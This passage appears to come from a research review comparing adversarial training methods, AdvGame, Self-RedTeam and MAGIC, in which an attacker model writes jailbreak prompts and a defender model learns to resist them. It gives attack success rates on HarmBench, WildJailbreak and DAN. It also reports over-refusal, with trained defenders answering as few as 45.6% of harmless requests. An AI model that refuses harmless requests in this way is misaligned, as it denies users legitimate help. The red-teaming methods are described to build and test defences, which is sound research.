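AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in more than the attacker's reward. It uses separate models for the two roles, and its judge compares pairs of responses instead of scoring each one. A moving average of recent versions of each model, which changes more smoothly than the latest version, writes the prompts and responses for training. Paulus and colleagues tested several variants on Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded:

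| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame variant closest to Self-RedTeam | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |
| AdvGame with a fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame with a judge that scores single responses | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| AdvGame without the moving average | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The closest variant keeps the new attacker reward and the separate models, but its judge gives scores and its training algorithm resembles Self-RedTeam's. It retains 16% of AdvGame's advantage over Self-RedTeam on HarmBench, 58% on WildJailbreak and 18% on DAN. Separating the two models may account for part of this smaller improvement.

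The test with the fixed attacker is more informative. That attacker was trained only to write in the required format, with no reward for fooling the defender, yet the defender trained against it kept between 75% and 97% of AdvGame's advantage. Without the moving average, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on two of the three benchmarks, even though its attacker had the new reward. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the way AdvGame trains the defender.

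MAGIC is further evidence that a zero-sum reward does not prevent a defender from becoming robust. Its attacker's reward is zero-sum apart from a term for format, yet Wen and colleagues report results on HarmBench close to AdvGame's. They use separate models for the attacker and defender, and first train the attacker on worked examples of rewriting. No team has measured the effect of the attacker's reward directly by changing it and keeping everything else the same.

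### Refusing too much

A defender that refuses every request also refuses all the harmful ones, so a safety score means little without a measure of how often the defender answers harmless requests. Over-refusal is worse on Llama 3.1 8B, another small model. AdvGame reduced the success rate of attacks on WildJailbreak from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of suspicious-looking harmless requests that the model answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. The variant closest to Self-RedTeam reduced the attack success rate to 1.5% but answered only 45.6% of the harmless requests.

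If both kinds of error are equally bad, AdvGame does better than the original Llama model only when more than 36% of these requests are harmful. For Qwen, the break-even point is about 8%.

Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop to a weak attacker, which generated too few difficult harmless requests for the defender to train on. They report a similar drop, to 72.8%, when they trained Llama with Self-RedTeam themselves. Liu and colleagues report 93.6% for their own version, so the result may depend heavily on details of training or judging. AdvGame raised the share of requests that Llama answered from 84.4% to 88.0% on a different set, made up of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

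MAGIC's experiments suggest that training against an attacker that keeps learning can reduce a defender's needless refusals but also make it less safe. With a frozen attacker, the defender allowed 12.7% of harmful WildJailbreak requests and answered 91.6% of the harmless ones. With a learning attacker, it allowed 19.8% and answered 96.8%.

### One attacker reward at a time

Each of the three methods trains its defender against an attacker with one fixed reward. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC use the negative of the defender's reward, with small additions, and AdvGame uses the narrower reward in the table above. None of them tests robustness over a set of attacker rewards. Their benchmarks include many kinds of attack, but nearly all are meant to obtain a harmful answer.

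Ehrenberg and colleagues' experiments on images suggest how to run the missing test. Researchers could train one attacker to provoke harmful answers, another to provoke needless refusals and a third to provoke gibberish, then test every defender against all three. The third attacker would be especially informative for AdvGame, whose attacker isn't trained to find prompts that produce gibberish.
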